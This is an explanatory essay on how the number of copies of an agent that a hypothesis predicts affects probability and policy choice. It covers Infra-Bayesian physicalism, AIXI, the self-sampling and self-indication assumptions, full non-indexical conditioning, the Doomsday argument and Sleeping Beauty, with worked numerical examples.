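# How many copies of an agent a hypothesis predicts, and how that affects the choice of policy

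## What does it mean for a hypothesis to predict copies of an agent?

An agent that reasons about the whole universe, including itself, has to consider hypotheses that differ in how many copies of the agent exist. Suppose the agent is a computer program that receives pictures from a camera and responds to each one by moving a robot arm. A copy of the agent is any physical process that runs this program on some input. Under one hypothesis, the universe contains only thin gas, and nothing runs the program. Under another, there is a single inhabited planet, where one laboratory runs the program once. Under a third, the universe is so large that a thousand laboratories run it, each with its camera in a different room. These hypotheses predict zero, one and a thousand copies of the agent, respectively.

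How an agent should use such numbers is a question for decision theory and for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they should reason. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a theory (IBP) in which an agent locates itself in the world by finding where its own program runs. A hypothesis in IBP may contain no copies, one copy or several, or may leave the number uncertain. IBP uses an operation called the bridge transform to define "the universe runs this program" precisely, but the everyday sense of the phrase is enough to set up the problem.

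### Hypotheses, policies and losses

Each of the three theories is a hypothesis, meaning a complete candidate description of the world. The agent gives every hypothesis a weight before it has any evidence. These weights add up to one, and together they are the agent's prior. In formal theories of induction, simpler hypotheses usually get more weight, which is a version of Occam's razor.

A history is the sequence of actions and observations that the agent remembers at some moment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the history before step t as a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁, where each a is an action and each e is what the agent perceives after it. A policy fixes what the agent does after every history it might observe, so a policy with no randomness is a function from histories to actions. Even tiny problems have many such policies.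 An agent with two possible actions, two possible observations and two moments of choice can face five histories: the empty one at the start and the four combinations of a first action and a first observation. It therefore has 2⁵, or 32, policies to choose from.

Loss is a number from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) that measures how bad an outcome is for the agent. To compare policies, the agent works out the loss of each policy under each hypothesis, multiplies by the weight of the hypothesis, and adds up the results. The sum is the policy's expected loss, and the agent picks the policy for which it is smallest. For an agent that acts only once, choosing a policy just means choosing an action. Let it move its arm left or right, with two hypotheses, A and B, about what the arm is connected to:

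| | Weight | Loss if left | Loss if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss | | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Moving left has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, and moving right has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. The agent therefore moves right, even though A is more probable and left is the better action under A. The choice changes the loss by 0.6 under B but only 0.3 under A, which more than makes up for B's lower probability.

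### Identical and diverging copies

The copies in the thousand-laboratory universe are diverging copies, meaning that they have different histories, because every camera shows a different room. If all thousand laboratories fed the program the same pictures in the same order, the copies would be identical copies, which are separate physical runs of the agent with the same history. Copies can also start out identical and diverge later. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gives the example of an agent about to enter a room that will be red or green. On some hypotheses, the universe runs the agent on both inputs, and from then on there are two copies with different memories.

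The difference between identical and diverging copies matters because a policy takes a history as its input. Identical copies have the same history, so a deterministic policy makes them all act alike, and an agent with a thousand of them is making one decision that takes effect in a thousand places. Diverging copies have different histories, so the agent can make several decisions in a single policy, such as going left in the red room and right in the green one.

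People disagree about whether those thousand places should weigh more than one. Kosoy thinks they should not. She told Filan that in IBP it makes no difference whether the universe runs one copy of the agent on a certain input or 80, and that the number of such copies is not even well defined. Her theory does, however, treat the red-room copy and the green-room copy as distinct.

### The Cartesian agent

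Much formal work on ideal agents doesn't need to count copies of the agent, because it models the agent as outside the world. Kosoy and Appel describe this approach as assuming that the universe divides crisply into an agent and an environment, which interact only through the agent's actions and observations. An agent modelled this way is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The standard example is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal ideal of general intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter report a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

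AIXI's hypotheses are environments. An environment is a rule, written ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), that gives the probability of each sequence of percepts if the agent takes a given sequence of actions. As percepts arrive, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave them, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Every environment is defined in terms of an agent's actions and percepts, so the statement "there is an agent" is true under all of them. Learning it would leave the weights unchanged, so the agent's existence cannot favour one hypothesis over another. The gas-filled universe of the opening example is not among AIXI's hypotheses, because it has no one to receive percepts. The closest hypothesis the mathematics allows is an environment in which the exchange of actions and percepts stops at some point.

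Kosoy and Appel count it as a defect that a Cartesian agent does not treat its own existence as evidence. Their example is the theory of evolution. People count it in the theory's favour that it explains how they came to exist, and then use the theory to predict other things, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thinking agents arise with probability 0.9 under a theory of natural selection and 0.01 under a rival theory of pure chance assembly, and that both theories start with equal weight. A reasoner who treats its own existence as evidence then gives natural selection a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. A Cartesian agent stays at 50 per cent until some observation favours one of the theories.

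It is less clear how much the Cartesian agent loses by this. It can still watch bacteria under a microscope and learn that they become resistant. Kosoy states the complaint most strongly in the interview with Filan, where she says that whatever happened before the agent existed is "just not defined at all" in the Cartesian framework. That seems too strong, because an environment can be a program that computes a long past before it produces the first percept. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later extension of the theory, makes a weaker claim that is enough for the argument from evolution: it is unclear how a Cartesian agent could use the fact that one hypothesis predicts its existence more strongly than another.

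Having the agent predict its own behaviour is not enough either. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses explain its actions much as they explain its percepts. But these hypotheses are still distributions over an agent's history, so a world without the agent remains hard to express. They also discuss a more radical proposal by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This model has no boundary between the agent and its environment, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

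### Knightian uncertainty and the worst-case rule

An agent that is part of the world may be unable to hold an exact hypothesis about the whole world, because that world includes the agent itself and perhaps others like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains this problem for AIXI. AIXI considers all environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, but AIXI itself does not belong to that class. If its environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among its hypotheses, and guarantees that require it to be there no longer apply.

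Kosoy's answer, which she developed before IBP under the name infra-Bayesianism, draws on a way of representing belief that statisticians and economists already used. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the agent keeps a set of probability distributions instead of settling on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of the set as a committee in which every member has a precise opinion. Each option then has one expected loss per member, so the agent needs a rule for comparing options. The worst-case rule picks the option whose highest expected loss across the members is lowest.

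A coin's chance of heads, p, is between 0.3 and 0.6. The agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or decline. A winning bet has loss 0, a losing bet has loss 1, and declining has loss 0.5.

| Choice | Expected loss | Range over the set | Worst case | If p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 − p | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Tails | p | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Decline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

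An agent that replaced the interval with its midpoint, 0.45, would bet on tails, while one that follows the worst-case rule declines. If it had to bet, it could limit its expected loss to 0.5 by tossing its own fair coin to choose the side, since ½(1 − p) + ½p is ½ for any p.

The worst-case rule is one of six that Troffaes (2018) compares in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. Another is the opposite policy of judging each option by its best case, which here recommends tails. The usual argument that something beyond a single probability is needed comes from Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 1961, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences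 if people maximise their expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. The worst-case rule yields both preferences, because the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" against 1/3 for "not blue". The urn is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, since some experiments find this pattern less often than the literature assumes, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) trace it to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged the odds.

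Kosoy adopts the rule for a different reason, which is that it guarantees a minimum expected performance. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, an imaginary adversary called Murphy picks the worst environment in the set. If the true environment is in the set, the agent does at least as well in expectation as it would against Murphy, and usually better, because no real adversary is choosing the environment. Averaging over the set doesn't guarantee this. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a learnable pattern and the odd-numbered bits follow something outside the agent's prior. An ordinary Bayesian agent can fail to learn the pattern in the even-numbered bits, because its errors about the odd-numbered ones distort the weights of all its hypotheses. The rule also makes the agent cautious, to a degree that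 depends entirely on how wide the set is. With an interval from 0 to 1, both bets on the coin have a worst-case loss of 1, so the agent declines to bet if declining has any fixed loss below 1, unless it can hedge.

IBP uses both kinds of uncertainty. The agent's prior gives ordinary weights to the hypotheses, and a single hypothesis may contain a set of distributions, which the agent judges by its worst member.

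### How probable a hypothesis is, and how much it should influence the agent

Suppose the agent in the robot arm example moves half of its prior to the gas-filled universe, leaving hypothesis A with weight 0.3 and B with 0.2. Nothing runs the agent in that universe, so its loss there is the same whatever policy it adopts. If that loss is 0.7, the expected loss of moving left is 0.06 + 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.59, and that of moving right is 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.56. The agent still moves right because the gas-filled universe, though now the most probable hypothesis, adds 0.35 to both expected losses. Kosoy similarly told Filan that an agent can "more or less" safely ignore a world in which it does not exist.

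How probable a hypothesis is and how much it should influence what the agent does are therefore separate questions. Anthropic rules such as the self-indication assumption, the self-sampling assumption and full non-indexical conditioning differ on how the observers in a hypothesis should affect its probability. When Kosoy and Appel write that hypotheses which predict the agent's existence gain an advantage, they mean that such hypotheses have more influence on the choice of policy, not that they are more probable.

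In the evolution example, the two approaches give the same ratio. Suppose a choice changes the agent's loss by the same amount under either theory of its origin, provided the agent exists. The choice then matters with probability 0.9 under natural selection and 0.01 under chance assembly, so natural selection has 90 times the influence, the same ratio as when existence is treated as evidence. This agreement depends on there being at most one copy of the agent. If one hypothesis predicts a single copy and another predicts a thousand, a rule that counts observers may multiply the second hypothesis's probability by a thousand. The second hypothesis's influence, however, depends on whether the copies are identical or diverging and on how the loss combines what happens to them.

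## How should the number of observers change the probability of a hypothesis?

People can only observe a universe that contains people, which limits what they can learn from some observations. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, compares the problem to fishing with a net that lets small fish escape. A catch of only large fish is then no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. Likewise, every intelligent species finds that intelligent life arose on its own planet, however rare such life is elsewhere. This finding does not favour a universe where life is common over one where it is rare, provided that life arises somewhere in both. Bostrom accepts that our existence is evidence against a hypothesis on which there would probably be no observers.

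The dispute is about hypotheses that all predict observers but differ in how many they predict. Bostrom defends a version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and rejects the self-indication assumption (SIA). The statistician Radford Neal rejects SSA and wants to replace both rules with full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he presents FNC as ordinary probability theory applied to everything a person remembers.

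### Three rules and one example

Someone who follows the self-sampling assumption (SSA) reasons as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Bostrom uses SSA to explain why the next lane on a motorway so often seems faster. Lanes are often slow because they are crowded. If 30 of the 40 cars on a stretch of road are in the slow lane, a random driver has a 75 per cent chance of being in it, and for that driver the next lane really is faster.

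To write the rules as formulas, let N be the number of observers in the reference class if a hypothesis is true, and let n be the number of them who have exactly your evidence. Each rule multiplies the prior of the hypothesis by a factor, after which the results are rescaled to sum to one:

| Rule | Factor |
|---|---|
| SSA | n / N |
| SIA | n |
| FNC | 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ |

In the formula for FNC, ε is the chance that any one observer has exactly your memories and perceptions. If the observers are independent, (1 − ε)ᴺ is the chance that none of them does, so the factor is the chance that at least one does.

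Bostrom states SIA differently, as multiplying the prior by N, and then applies SSA. Neal points out that N then cancels, since N × n/N is n. The combined result therefore doesn't depend on the reference class, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence. People often use "SIA" to mean both steps together, as in the table.

Suppose that theory A predicts one observer, theory B predicts ten and theory C predicts none. Each has a prior of 1/3, and you know only that you exist.

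| | A (1 observer) | B (10 observers) | C (no observers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| SIA | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0 |
| FNC, ε = 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0 |
| FNC, ε = 0.5 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0 |
| FNC, ε = 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0 |

Your existence eliminates C under every rule. SSA gives A and B equal weight, because every observer has your evidence under both and n/N is 1. SIA gives B ten times the weight of A. FNC gives almost the same answer as SIA when ε is small, because ten observers are then nearly ten times as likely as one to include somebody like you. When ε is close to 1, a single observer almost certainly has your evidence, so nine more make little difference.

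Now suppose the observers live in rooms numbered from 1, and you notice that you are in room 1. SSA now gives A ten times the weight of B, because the single observer under A had to be in room 1, while a random observer under B had a one in ten chance of being there. SIA makes A and B equally probable, because the room number cancels B's earlier advantage. FNC also makes them equally probable, because only the occupant of room 1 could have your memories, and the chance that this occupant has them is ε under both theories.

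FNC requires you to update on all your memories, and Neal shows why with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely. Every subject sits alone and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that somebody got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects is 6.9 per cent and the probability of one is 0.9 per cent. But you were bound to get some sequence, so it is odd that getting this one should change your estimate of the number of subjects. If you update instead on the fact that somebody with your age, schooling and opinion of rice pudding got this sequence, the chance that any given subject fits the description becomes tiny. The probability of n subjects is then n/210, which is 9.5 per cent for 20 subjects and 0.5 per cent for one. You get the same answer by reasoning that an experiment with more places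 was more likely to recruit you.

### The Doomsday argument

Replacing the numbered rooms with positions in the order of human births turns the example into the Doomsday argument. Bostrom credits Brandon Carter with discovering it and John Leslie with first setting it out clearly in print, in 1989. In Bostrom's illustration, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Based on ordinary evidence, such as the risks from asteroids and wars, the first hypothesis has a probability of 5 per cent and the second 95 per cent.

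Suppose you are roughly the 100 billionth human. Bostrom used 60 billion, but any birth rank up to 200 billion gives the same result. According to SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your chance of having this exact rank is 1 in 200 billion if there will ever be 200 billion humans, and 1 in 200 trillion if there will be 200 trillion. Your rank is a thousand times more probable under the smaller total, so the odds shift from 19 to 1 against that total to 1,000 to 19 in its favour.

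| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 95% |
| SSA, after learning your birth rank | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| SIA, before learning your birth rank | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| SIA, after learning your birth rank | 5% | 95% |

Bostrom compares the reasoning to drawing a ball from one of two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million, each numbered from 1. If both urns were equally likely and the ball is number 7, the chance that it came from the small urn is 99.999 per cent. Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't require you to have been physically selected at random from all humans, because it only specifies how probable your evidence should be under each hypothesis.

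Leslie emphasised that the argument raises the probability that the end is near but does not predict it. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a one in a million chance would end up giving it about one in a thousand. Richard Gott's 1993 version leaves out the prior. He reasoned that you probably observe anything at a random point in its duration, so with 95 per cent confidence its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. With 60 billion births so far, this gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. Bostrom objects that someone with explosives ready to destroy Stonehenge tonight should not estimate its future from its age, and we also have plenty of other evidence about the future of humanity.

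SIA removes the shift in Leslie's version. It first multiplies the odds in favour of 200 trillion humans by a thousand, because there are a thousand times as many people you might be. Learning your birth rank then divides the odds by a thousand. FNC gives the same answer in one step, because the chance that somebody has your birth rank and the rest of your memories is the same whether history ends soon after you or continues for millions of years.

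Even someone who accepts SSA can sometimes avoid the shift. If you know that the universe contains many intelligent species and what proportion of them die out early, SSA with all observers as the reference class makes it more likely that you belong to a long-lived species, because long-lived species contain more observers. Bostrom shows that this exactly offsets the evidence from your early rank. But if you don't know the proportion, your early rank is evidence that most species are short-lived, which makes it more likely that humanity is too.

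### Who belongs in the reference class?

The Doomsday argument works only if people in the far future belong to the same reference class as you. Neal asks whether the class includes extinct relatives of *Homo sapiens*, other great apes, or descendants with computers implanted in their brains. If people with implants don't count, and humanity won't colonise the galaxy without implants, then colonisation would add nobody to the class, and the argument gives no reason to think it unlikely. Neal considers it absurd that a judgement about who counts as human should change the probability of space travel.

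The same difficulty arises with beings that may not exist. Neal imagines that there will be 10¹² humans in total, and that Jupiter either has no inhabitants or will have 10¹⁶. If the reference class includes all intelligent beings, SSA reduces the odds that Jupiter is inhabited by a factor of about 10,000, because if it were, you would probably have been one of its inhabitants, but the odds do not change if the class includes only humans. Neal also applies the rules to the theory that bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans, so under SSA your being human is extremely strong evidence against the theory. Under SIA and FNC it is not evidence either way, because the theory's truth would not change how many observers have a human's memories.

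A more basic objection is that "observer" is not a physical category. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik asks whether a short computer program that prints one of its own variables counts as an observer, and whether two mirrors facing each other do. He doubts that a fundamental rule of reasoning can rest on a boundary people draw for convenience, though a category with some clear cases and some vague ones may be good enough for a rough estimate.

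Bostrom compares the choice of reference class to the choice of a prior, where some subjectivity is acceptable. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses beliefs about the world, and a reference class does not. Bostrom's more developed theory replaces observers with observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's life, and lets the reference class differ from one moment to another. He can therefore reject the Doomsday argument without accepting SIA, but he also has to justify how the reference class varies between moments.

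One way to avoid the choice is to count only observers with exactly your evidence. Then n and N would be equal, so the factor n/N would be 1 for every hypothesis under which anybody has your evidence. SSA would never produce a Doomsday shift, but it also couldn't explain why a successful experiment supports a theory in a universe so large that somebody sees the same result by accident.

### The presumptuous philosopher

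SIA avoids these problems with the reference class, but it strongly favors hypotheses that predict many observers. In Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two equally plausible ones, T₁ and T₂. Both describe a finite universe, with 10²⁴ observers under T₁ and 10³⁶ under T₂. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T₂ is already about a trillion times more likely.

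The philosopher has only applied SIA. If you might be any of the observers, n is 10²⁴ under T₁ and 10³⁶ under T₂, so equal priors become odds of 10¹² to 1 for T₂. If the physicists run the experiment anyway and get a result a million times more probable under T₁, the odds are still a million to one for T₂, and the philosopher concludes that the experiment was misleading. Knowing your birth rank among humans doesn't weaken the argument for T₂, because it is not a rank among all the observers in the universe. The argument would fail only if the additional observers could tell that they were not in our situation, for example by seeing a sky quite different from ours, because n would then be the same under both theories.

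Bostrom sees the same problem in much simpler cases. Suppose a wheel of fortune determines how many people will exist, with a one in a thousand chance of a million people and otherwise just one. If you know only that you exist, SIA gives a probability of 99.9 per cent that there are a million people. Bostrom finds this hard to believe, since your experience fits equally well with being the only person. In his view, existing people are a sample from actual observers, not from all possible observers. A messenger who picked a possible person at random could report that this person doesn't exist, but you could never have discovered that you don't exist.

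The objection is stronger when the universe might be infinite. If one hypothesis predicts finitely many observers in your situation and another predicts infinitely many, SIA gives the infinite one a probability of 1, however small its prior was. Bostrom thinks the size of the universe is a scientific question, which nobody can settle just by noticing that they exist. SIA also can't compare two hypotheses that both predict infinitely many such observers, because the ratio of the two numbers is undefined. The problem is milder under FNC. The chance that somebody has your memories can't exceed 1, so an infinite universe may get a very large advantage, but not an infinite one.

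Defenders of SIA reply that infinities also cause trouble for expected-utility theory and for theories of ethics that add up welfare. But this doesn't explain how a reasoner who follows SIA could ever learn that the universe is finite.

### Arguments for counting observers

Neal uses the example of a sailor to support SIA's results in finite cases. The sailor visits two ports, and in each a woman wants to have a child with him. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each of them. If it lands heads, he has only one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and neither you nor your mother knows whether he had another.

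Your mother can work out the probability of heads without any anthropic rule. She had a 1/2 chance of having the sailor's child if the coin landed heads, and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. You know everything she knows, so it would be strange for you to disagree. SIA gives the same answer, because there are twice as many children in your situation if the coin landed tails. SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class is the sailor's children. It gives about 1/3 if the class is all people, since one more child then doubles the number of people in your situation but hardly changes the size of the class. Neal thinks the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides how often someone wakes up, has the same structure.

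He then applies the test of agreeing with a well-informed companion to a real dispute in astronomy. In 1983 Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy, perhaps between 1 and 10 per cent of it. If the figure is 10 per cent, and an equally plausible rival theory holds that such planets form everywhere, someone who accepts SIA starts with odds of 10 to 1 against Marochnik, because his theory predicts a tenth as many observers. If astronomers then find that the sun is in the special region, the odds return to even, because the sun had to be there under Marochnik's theory and had a one in ten chance of being there under the rival. Someone who accepts SSA but not SIA starts with even odds and ends up favouring Marochnik by 10 to 1.

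Neal thinks even odds are the sensible result. Finding a certain fish in a nearby acidic lake doesn't show whether it lives only in acidic lakes. To learn that, we would have to look in a lake that isn't acidic. He then gives a closer analogy, in which a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in every star, whichever hypothesis about planets is true. Those in our sun would treat the existence of humans as evidence against Marochnik by a factor of ten, until they learned that the sun is in the special region. They would then have the same information as us and assign even odds.

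An SSA reasoner can agree with these star-beings by putting humans and star-beings in the same reference class. But the star-beings must then begin by favouring Marochnik 10 to 1, just because his theory makes beings like them a larger share of all observers. The final odds also depend on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant to a theory about planets. The odds are 10 to 1 for Marochnik if each star has a dozen star-beings, but 1 to 1 if each star has trillions.

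The example does not fully vindicate the presumptuous philosopher. Neal defends SIA's answer when theories differ in how densely observers are spread through space, but thinks nothing clear follows when they differ in the size of the universe. Bostrom's T₂ describes a larger universe, not a more crowded one, so Neal leaves that case open. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković reply to the physicist Ken Olum, who had used SIA against the Doomsday argument. They judge his defence of SIA unsuccessful, and add that rejecting SIA does not commit anyone to the Doomsday argument, because a better theory of selection effects can avoid both.

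### Is SSA any less presumptuous?

SSA can produce equally extreme confidence by reasoning alone. Suppose humans knew they were the first intelligent species in the universe. SIA would then be neutral between T₁ and T₂, because both predict the same number of observers in our situation. SSA, with all observers in the reference class, would favour T₁ by a trillion to one, because humans would make up a trillion times larger share of all observers under T₁ than under T₂. The numbered-rooms example shows the same reversal. Neal calls such Doomsday-like arguments just as presumptuous as the philosopher's.

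Defenders of SIA also argue that SSA's version is worse, because it overrides known chances of events that have not yet happened. Suppose you are the only person in existence and a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow. If it lands tails, a million more people will come to exist, all of whom will know that they came later. SSA gives odds of about a million to one for heads, because if the coin landed tails you would be an extraordinarily early member of the reference class. SIA gives heads a probability of 50 per cent. SIA departs from 50 per cent when a coin has already determined how many people are in your situation, but then the toss may have affected whether you exist, as it did for the sailor's child.

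Bostrom himself describes an even stranger consequence in a story about Adam and Eve. They know they are the first two humans and that, if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam doesn't want to go hunting, so the couple resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer walks past their cave. The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand. Suppose that, with a child, the total number of people would be two billion. Adam's chance of being among the first two is then one in a billion if no deer comes, and 1 if a deer comes and they remain the only people. The prior odds of 9,999 to 1 against a deer become about 100,000 to 1 in favour, so it looks as if Adam can make a deer appear by resolving to have a child unless one does.

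Bostrom argues that SSA does not give Adam any such power. It gives him a reason to expect a deer, but he may be rational and still wrong. Someone outside the reference class who knew the same facts would put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. If we pretend that the story is true, we also know that billions of people were born after Adam, so we can say that no deer would have come if he had tried. Adam can't use this argument because he doesn't know about us.

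This removes the suggestion of magic, but Adam is still confident that a deer will come when it almost certainly won't. Bostrom finds the remaining consequences repugnant enough to justify moving beyond SSA with a single reference class for all observers. SIA avoids Adam's mistake without changing the reference class. There are two people at the start of history whether or not a deer comes, so under SIA he should give a deer a probability of one in ten thousand.

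In finite cases this comparison favours SIA. The presumptuous philosopher is still an awkward case for SIA, but SSA has equally awkward cases and also needs a reference class, which nobody knows how to choose. Some defenders of SIA therefore accept the philosopher's conclusion because the rule is simple and works elsewhere. SIA's behaviour in infinite universes is a stronger reason to look for another rule.

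### FNC and irrelevant details

FNC agrees with SIA in most of these examples and needs neither a reference class nor a separate principle about existence. But it depends on details that seem irrelevant. If theory A has one observer, theory B has ten, and all the observers begin with identical evidence, then ε is 1 and FNC makes the theories equally probable. If each observer then tosses a fair coin ten times, any particular sequence has a chance of 1 in 1,024, so whichever one you see, the probability of B rises to about 91 per cent. You could have predicted this rise before the first toss, which conflicts with the usual principle that if you know you will soon have good reason to believe something more strongly, you already have that reason now.

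Neal would answer that people never start from ε = 1. Even when Sleeping Beauty wakes up twice in the same room, a fly may crawl up the wall on one occasion and down it on the other, and her heart rate will differ slightly. Real memories are so detailed that ε is tiny from the beginning, and a few coin tosses make no difference. This defence is reasonable for human beings but weaker for a computer program whose memory holds only a few bits, because identical copies of such a program are easy to make. Until some random input makes the copies differ, the probability of a hypothesis under FNC depends on little more than whether the hypothesis predicts that the program runs at all. The same is true for people in a universe so large that somebody is bound to have their exact memories.

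Tomasik discussed several ways of repairing FNC for very large universes, but in 2015 he added an ending in which he called most of his earlier reasoning partly confused. He now prefers to think of himself as all his copies at once and to leave the probabilities of hypotheses at their ordinary, non-anthropic values. The number of copies can still affect what he does. If theory A predicts one copy of an altruist, theory B predicts ten, and each copy can save one life, then an altruist who considers the theories equally probable has ten times as much at stake under B.

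## Can an agent choose a policy without deciding which copy it is?

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, builds a decision theory for agents that reason like Tomasik's altruist. An agent that follows the theory asks which policy it would want all its copies to follow, given what it cares about. It does not need to know the probability that it is a particular copy. The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers describe with payoffs, where more is better, instead of losses.

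### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but she can't tell what day it is when she wakes. Tails therefore produces two identical copies of her, one on each day. When she wakes up, how probable should she think heads is?

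Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking up. Thirders answer 1/3 because there are three possible awakenings, she can't tell them apart, and only one follows heads. SSA gives the halfer's answer if the reference class is Beauty's awakenings in the experiment, and SIA gives the thirder's.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she learns it is Monday |
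|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer (SSA) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Thirder (SIA) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last column is awkward for halfers. The experimenters could toss the coin on Monday night instead, and a halfer who knew it was Monday would then give a fair coin a 2/3 chance of landing heads that night. Armstrong observes that 1/2 seems right both before and after Beauty learns the day, but that the usual rule for updating doesn't allow both. "Double halfers" answer 1/2 in both cases and give up that rule.

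Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter. In 1,000 experiments there will be about 500 tails and 1,500 awakenings. If Beauty says "tails" every time she wakes up, she will be right in about 1,000 of the 1,500 awakenings but in only about 500 of the 1,000 experiments.

Bets raise the same difficulty. Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can buy a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She will make the same choice on both days, since she has the same information. If she adds up her winnings, a policy of buying has an expected value of ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she averages her winnings over her awakenings, the expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x, or ½ − x, so she should buy only below 1/2. At a price of 0.60, a Beauty who adds expects to gain 0.10 and a Beauty who averages expects to lose 0.10, although they agree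 about the coin and the experiment.

### The incubator and anthropic decision theory

On Sunday, Beauty can plan for both awakenings, but in Bostrom's incubator case nobody exists beforehand to make a plan. A machine creates one person if a coin lands heads, and two people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person created may buy the same ticket.

Armstrong argues that the lack of a planner makes no difference. According to his principle of irrelevant outside details, identical agents should decide alike in two problems with the same choices, consequences and probabilities, however the problems came about. If Beauty had also forgotten everything before Monday, and somebody offered to sell her those memories back before she bet, she would have no reason to buy them, because they wouldn't help her choose. People in the incubator should therefore follow the policy that a planner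 with their values would have chosen for them.

| What each person values | Result if heads | Result if tails | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total winnings | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Average winnings | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Own winnings, "physically" selfish | −x/2 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Own winnings, "psychologically" selfish | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

The coin keeps its probability of 1/2 throughout, and nobody has to guess which room they are in. The two selfish rows differ because the machine creates only one of the two possible people after heads. A physically selfish person cares about one particular body, which then has a 1/2 chance of existing. A psychologically selfish person cares about whichever person is created, since that person has the same mind. For the selfish cases, Armstrong must also assume that agents should decide alike whenever their possible joint decisions give each of them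 the same utilities. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object to this assumption.

Average value also has SSA's problem with reference classes, because enlarging the group Beauty cares about has the same effect as enlarging the reference class. Suppose she includes Ω other people in the average, none of whom is offered a ticket. The most she will pay for a ticket is then 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is 0.50 if there are no others, 0.65 if there are ten, and almost 2/3 if there are a thousand.

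Armstrong uses the theory to explain the presumptuous philosopher. In his version, the small universe contains one philosopher and the large universe contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who values total winnings should bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all his copies there would win too. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher should bet only at even odds. But by Armstrong's own classification, that is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher, and a physically selfish one would accept the extreme odds.

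The Doomsday argument becomes a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives some danger, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability occurs. Suppose that probability is 1/2, and that there will be 200 trillion humans in total if humanity survives and 200 billion if it does not. Someone who values average welfare will value the second coupon about 500 times as much as the first, because it sometimes pays out when the population is small and £1 raises the average a thousand times more. This person may look afraid of extinction but still gives survival its ordinary probability of 1/2.

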